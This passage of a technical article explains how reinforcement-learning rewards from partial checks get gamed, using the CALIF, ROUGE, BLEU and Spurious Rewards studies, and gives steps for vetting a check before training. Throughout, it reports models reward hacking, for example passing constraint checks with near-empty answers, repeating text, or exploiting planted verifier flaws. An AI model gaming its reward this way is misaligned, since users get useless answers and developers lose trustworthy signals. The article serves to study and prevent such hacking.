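Yoon and colleagues first tried the obvious correction, adding 0.1·exp(ℓ) to the reward of any response that met at least one constraint. This taught the model to repeat itself, because a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict. The average ℓ rose to −0.68, and responses grew from 485 tokens to 1,677. Only 18% of pairs of neighbouring tokens were distinct, compared with 71% before training. Quality fell to 1.91, below the 2.16 from the constraint reward alone.

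### Two reference responses and three rewards

CALIF therefore rewards a likelihood within a range and does not push it ever higher. Before training, the starting model writes two responses for each prompt:

- One answers the request with its constraints. Its likelihood given the request alone is the lower bound, ℓ₀.
- The other answers the request without the constraints. Its likelihood is the upper bound, ℓ₁.

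The lower bound stands for how well the model stuck to the request before training, when it also had constraints to meet. The upper bound stands for a natural answer with no constraint in the way. Meeting a constraint shouldn't make text more predictable than that, so a higher likelihood is a sign of repetition. With v for the average of the constraint checks, the reward is

```
v          if ℓ < ℓ₀
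v + 0.1    if ℓ₀ ≤ ℓ ≤ ℓ₁ and v > 0
0          if ℓ > ℓ₁
```

Suppose the bounds for the sky prompt are −1.5 and −1.1, and three responses all meet the length and keyword constraints. The likelihoods here are invented.

| Response | ℓ | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Scatter scatter" | −5.0 | 1 |
| A short explanation that uses "scatter" twice | −1.3 | 1.1 |
| A stock phrase repeated until just under 60 words | −0.7 | 0 |

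A response that meets no constraint earns 0 wherever it falls. If the lower bound is above the upper one, no response can earn the bonus.

The empty answer still gets 1, only 0.1 less than the explanation. As with the judge's bonus, GRPO can amplify this small difference. If all eight responses to a prompt pass and four earn the bonus, the advantages are again +1 and −1. Such splits should be common early in training because the lower bound comes from a random response by the same model, so about half of the model's first responses should be above it.

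This explanation is an inference, because it assumes that GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Yoon and colleagues cite the original version, which does, but they don't say whether they kept that step. Dr. GRPO, the variant that Ackermann and colleagues used, only subtracts the mean, which would shrink the advantages to +0.05 and −0.05. CALIF preserved quality on Qwen3-1.7B with every bonus tried, from 0.001 to 1. This favours the explanation, because a bonus of 0.001 should have had almost no effect without the division.

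The bonus matters much less when some responses fail. If four of the eight fail, two pass with the bonus and two pass without it, their advantages are −1.00, +1.09 and +0.90 respectively. An empty answer that passes is then reinforced nearly as strongly as a full one. CALIF probably protects quality mainly in groups where the constraint scores are tied or nearly tied.

### Results

Yoon and colleagues trained the same five model configurations with CALIF as with IF-RLVR, using matched settings. These are the averages on IFBench:

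| | Constraints satisfied | Quality (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98% | 4.51 |
| IF-RLVR | 44.93% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64% | 4.59 |

The judge model also compared 1,500 pairs of responses. It preferred CALIF's response in 1,065 pairs and IF-RLVR's in 222, and the rest were ties. On prompts where a model passed both before and after training, IF-RLVR lowered quality, while CALIF left it unchanged.

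On the earlier prompt about musical terms, the CALIF model used the required separators and also defined all four terms.

CALIF beat the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons on the three benchmarks that also grade substance, while IF-RLVR beat them in 14. The gains are clearest on AdvancedIF. Usefulness on ComplexBench hardly changed, and three of CALIF's five losses were on that measure.

| Configuration | AdvancedIF, all criteria met | ComplexBench usefulness |
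|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.1 → 19.3 | 51.1 → 51.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 23.9 → 26.5 | 54.9 → 55.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.9 → 34.1 | 60.3 → 59.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 41.1 → 46.2 | 63.3 → 63.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | 27.7 → 32.9 | 58.9 → 58.6 |

CALIF seems to have made answers better at meeting requirements while keeping them about as useful as before. IF-RLVR, by contrast, reduced usefulness by an average of 6 points.

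It also adds little computation. The starting model generates two extra responses per prompt before training, compared with the 32 that the trained model generates over four passes through the data. During training, the reference policy processes each finished response at most one extra time, and developers who use a KL penalty already keep that policy in memory. A reasoning judge, by contrast, can take up most of each training step.

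### Removing one bound at a time

Yoon and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B to test whether CALIF needs both bounds.

| Qwen3-1.7B | Constraints satisfied | Quality | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22% | 3.98 | 485 |
| IF-RLVR | 41.44% | 2.16 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67% | 3.51 | 780 |

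Without the lower bound, an empty answer gets the same bonus as a full one, and the result looks just like IF-RLVR. Removing the upper bound makes responses longer and more predictable and lowers quality by half a point.

CALIF also gained 6.6 points on constraint satisfaction, compared with 0.8 for a stronger KL penalty (β = 0.05) at the same quality. Even without a KL penalty, CALIF improved constraint satisfaction and largely preserved quality.

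Setting each bound from a single random response seems to do little harm in practice, though it looks fragile. When a constraint barely affects the answer, for instance, about half of the model's early responses should be more likely than the upper bound and get no reward, however good they are. But removing the upper bound raised constraint satisfaction by only two points, and setting the bounds from eight responses of each kind gave similar results.

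### What CALIF takes for granted

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a limit on every method of this kind. They consider a program that accepts all correct responses and some incorrect ones. The training record contains the prompts, the responses, the verdicts and the model's probabilities. If the "correct" and "incorrect" labels on the accepted responses were swapped, the record would stay the same, because the program accepted both groups. Any update that makes errors rarer under the original labels would make correct responses rarer under the swapped ones. So no method that relies on this record alone can guarantee fewer errors without losing correct responses.

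The proof covers the KL penalty, and it should cover CALIF too, since CALIF uses only the verdicts and the starting model's probabilities. But the proof only rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible labelling, including one where "Scatter scatter" is the right answer and a proper explanation is wrong. CALIF can work in practice because it assumes that the starting model's natural answers are mostly good. Moya and colleagues instead recommend auditing some of the accepted responses for correctness, which requires a second judge, but only for that sample. In their experiments, including one with a language model, a correction based on partial audits reduced accepted errors and increased correct responses.

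CALIF's assumption can fail in several ways. If the starting model gives a thin answer to the constrained prompt, the lower bound is so low that other thin answers can earn the bonus. A model that answers badly from the start also gets no training pressure to improve, and average quality stayed at a mediocre 4.6 out of 10.

Likelihood is also a weak indicator of truth, because a small model can assign a false sentence as high a likelihood as a true one. When asked about relativistic speed, the CALIF model wrote a full explanation that the judge scored 7 out of 10, compared with 2 for IF-RLVR. But the explanation wrongly attributes slowing time and increasing mass to the formula for adding velocities.

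CALIF's largest drawback is that it loses 57% of IF-RLVR's gain in constraint satisfaction. The lower bound may cause much of this loss. On a hard constraint, the starting model usually writes a normal answer and fails, which sets the bound at the likelihood of normal prose. A genuine attempt to start each word with the next letter of the alphabet would have a likelihood far below that bound, so it would get no more reward than gibberish that passes. However, some of the lost gain did not benefit users, because it came from responses like "config".

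All the evidence for CALIF comes from one preprint by the team that designed it, on models with at most 8 billion parameters. The team tested the bounds, the bonus and the KL penalty only on the smallest of these models. As with the IF-RLVR results, the team did not repeat the training runs.

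## When is a partial check enough?

A partial check is enough when a model rarely finds responses that pass the check but lack something a user needs. How often this happens depends on the model and the length of training as well as the check. Researchers have used similar checks as rewards with opposite results, and comparing those cases helps show why the results differed.

### Word overlap as a reward

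Researchers working on automatic summaries faced this problem years before the term RLVR existed. They used ROUGE, a family of scores that count the words and word sequences a summary shares with one written by a person. ROUGE doesn't test whether the sentences are grammatical.

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, first trained a small neural network to imitate human-written summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. They then continued training in two separate runs, one with ROUGE-L as the only reward and one that combined ROUGE-L with the original imitation objective. Human raters scored summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, with five raters for each summary.

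| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on ROUGE had the lowest human ratings but the highest score on ROUGE-1, which counts the single words a summary shares with a reference summary. Its summary of an article about a Formula 1 race starts sensibly but breaks down into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the imitation model's summary of the same article.

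*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had much better results with BLEU, a similar score from machine translation. BLEU measures how many of a response's sequences of one to four words also appear in a reference answer. If the response has c words and the reference is longer, with r words, BLEU also multiplies the score by exp(1 − r/c). Against a 50-word reference, this factor would be about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ for "Scatter scatter", the empty answer that got full marks from the constraint check, so its BLEU score would be almost zero.

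Chang and colleagues trained three models with GRPO on 5,000 prompts where the starting model's answers had low BLEU scores. The table shows their average scores on four chat benchmarks, judged by GPT-4.1-mini.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
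| Imitating the references for as many steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

BLEU did nearly as well as the reward model. Two of the paper's co-authors, who hadn't seen any outputs before, also compared 120 pairs of responses from the 7B models without knowing which model wrote which. One rated the BLEU model's response at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%.

The last row of the table suggests that much of the improvement came from the references. Imitating them for the same number of steps worked about as well as the BLEU reward, and better for the 3B model.

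### Why did BLEU work when ROUGE failed?

The number of references doesn't explain the difference, since both main experiments used one per prompt. Reference quality probably doesn't explain the earlier failure either, because people had written the summaries that Paulus and colleagues used. Chang and colleagues found that poor references make BLEU much less useful, though. When they used it to predict which of two responses people preferred, references from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave over 72% agreement. References from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 60.9%, which is worse than always choosing the longer response (65.1%).

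The choice of score may have contributed. ROUGE-L gives credit for words in the right order even when other words come between them, so fragments can score highly. BLEU gives more credit for intact phrases. But ROUGE-L predicted people's preferences about as well as BLEU in the tests by Chang and colleagues, and a reward that combined the two also worked.

The starting model seems the most likely explanation. The 2017 network was tiny by current standards and had learned to write from about 287,000 news articles. If it sometimes wrote fragments, reinforcement learning could have made them more common. Qwen2.5-7B had learned from far more text and probably almost never wrote fragments, so GRPO had few to reinforce.

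Chang and colleagues also stopped after one pass through their prompts, or 1,250 steps, and say they did not fully explore longer training. Paulus and colleagues don't report how long their reinforcement learning lasted, so we can't compare the lengths of the two runs. A longer run with BLEU might also have damaged the answers.

### A reward for putting the answer in a box

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested a much weaker check. On mathematics problems, they rewarded any response that had something inside `\boxed{}`, whether or not the answer was right, so `\boxed{0}` would earn full reward on every problem.

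Training with the format reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, from 49.4% to 71.4% in 150 steps. After 300 steps, the reported gain was 13.8 points, compared with 29.1 points when the reward required a correct answer. The format reward rarely helped Llama and OLMo 2 models, and it made some of them worse.

Shao and colleagues trace much of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing tendency to write Python code. Before training, 65% of its solutions contained code, although the model couldn't run it and had to predict the output. Those solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 35.0% for the rest. After 150 steps with the format reward, 93% of solutions contained code. When the researchers rewarded boxed answers only if the solution contained no Python, the format reward stopped helping.

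The same habit hurt an OLMo 2 model that wrote code in 98% of its solutions. Its accuracy was 21% with code and 40% without. The format reward alone made this model worse, but adding the ban on Python produced a gain of 8.9 points.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B achieved much of the improvement without training. Its accuracy rose to 64.4% when the researchers made every response start with "Let's solve this using Python". Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly criticize reported gains from reinforcement learning, saying they should at least exceed the gains from better prompting, which requires no training.

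Random rewards raised accuracy by 21.4 points after 300 steps, more than the format reward did, so the format reward's gains may have had little to do with the box. GRPO uses a rule called clipping to limit how much each update can change a response's probability. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping favours responses the model already tends to give, even when the rewards contain no information. Without clipping, random rewards gave no reliable improvement. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), clipped updates mainly change how varied the model's outputs are.

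Some of the improvement may also have come from memorized problems. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama 3.1 8B could reconstruct only 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains from spurious rewards mainly to this contamination. On a new set of problems, only correct rewards gave consistent improvements. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that specific layers of the network switch the model from reasoning to recalling answers.

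The results on AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data was collected, fit this explanation. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of the gains unsettled, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. Whichever explanation is right, the format reward mostly brought out what the model could already do or recall, so the gains are poor evidence that a format check can teach mathematics.

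BLEU's success is harder to dismiss in this way, because random rewards barely changed the 7B model's chat scores and lowered the 3B model's.

### Conditions for a safe check

A partial check might work because **unscored qualities sometimes improve along with the score**. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that when a model was trained with RLVR on the hardest level of MATH, its accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. Two measures of its reasoning also rose, from 0.23 to 0.51 and from 0.23 to 0.42. The same measures fell on some other tasks, so a developer can't assume that better answers will bring better reasoning.

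A score that matches quality well before training doesn't guarantee a good result either. Chang and colleagues compared several sources of references and found a correlation of only 0.34 between how well BLEU predicted people's preferences and how well the trained model performed.

It also helps if **the starting model already has the unscored qualities**, but this isn't enough. Before constraint training, the Tülu model answered ordinary requests well, but it still got much worse. It matters more how easily a model can find responses that earn the reward without those qualities.

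Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Egashira and colleagues planted flaws in a checker for arithmetic problems, so that it accepted wrong answers containing a particular feature. The damage depended on how often the model already produced the feature, multiplied by how much extra reward the feature brought. When the feature was the word "python", the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when it was trained with a correct checker. When the feature was the opening "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not learn to exploit a flaw that worked only half the time.

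Another study in their survey found that weak unit tests could be fairly harmless. The tests accepted some wrong programs and inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on other problems hardly changed. The wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 steps, perhaps because they shared no simple feature that the model could learn to produce. Very short answers, by contrast, pass many different constraint checks.

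**Light optimization** reduces the risk, as the final *Tülu 3* models suggest, but there is no safe number of steps. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which a judge sometimes accepted wrong responses. Five of ten otherwise similar runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty outputs, and stopped changing within about 170 steps. In another experiment, models took 68 to 478 steps to exploit six of the eight biases that researchers had planted in a judge, and never exploited the other two.

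A check can also be safe when **another training signal covers what it misses**. In the mixed run by Paulus and colleagues, the imitation objective applied to the same articles as the ROUGE reward, and the run scored higher on both readability and ROUGE than imitation alone. Adding mathematics problems to constraint training is less likely to protect an explanation of the sky, because no reward in the mixture depends on that explanation. The hybrid rewards described earlier avoid this gap by scoring the same response twice.

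Finally, **nobody may need the unscored qualities**. If a company trains a model to sort emails and its software reads only the label, checking the label covers everything the company wants, even if the rest of the output is unreadable. This is a strong reason to accept a partial check for a model with one job. It is weaker for a general assistant, because training on one task can change answers on others, as it did for the models Wei and colleagues trained.

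### How to vet a check before training

A developer can test most of these conditions cheaply before using a check as a reward.

1. **List what the check leaves unscored.** For the sky prompt, the list would include whether the explanation is correct, complete and readable. Cross out anything that no user will need, then note which of the remaining qualities another reward covers on the same prompts. If nothing is left, the check is probably enough.

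2. **Write the emptiest response that passes.** This takes a few seconds for a keyword check or a format reward. If "Scatter scatter" or `\boxed{0}` earns full marks, the check needs help from something else in training. If a high score requires most of a real answer, as it usually does with BLEU and a good reference, the check is harder to exploit.

3. **Measure how often the starting model passes, and with what.** Sample several responses to each of a few hundred prompts, run the check and have people or a judge rate the answers. Compare the quality of passing and failing responses to the same prompt. If the passing ones are worse, training will probably lower quality. Also count the nearly empty responses among those that pass, especially on prompts with very low pass rates.

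4. **Run a short trial and track quality outside the reward.** Rate answers both with and without constraints, follow their median length and include some trap instructions. Use more than one random seed, since some runs may collapse while others don't. Gupta and Joshi also recommend measuring the checker's errors on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. If the scores improve by a surprising amount, repeat the run with random rewards and with another model family, as *Spurious Rewards* recommends, and test on problems written after the model's training data.

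Even if none of 3,000 responses sampled in step 3 is nearly empty, the true rate of such responses could still be about 0.1%. A training run that samples three million responses, as most of the runs by Yoon and colleagues did, would then produce about 3,000 nearly empty ones even if the rate never rose. GRPO could reinforce any that passed the check, so the developer has to keep measuring quality through the full run and should decide beforehand how large a drop will stop training.
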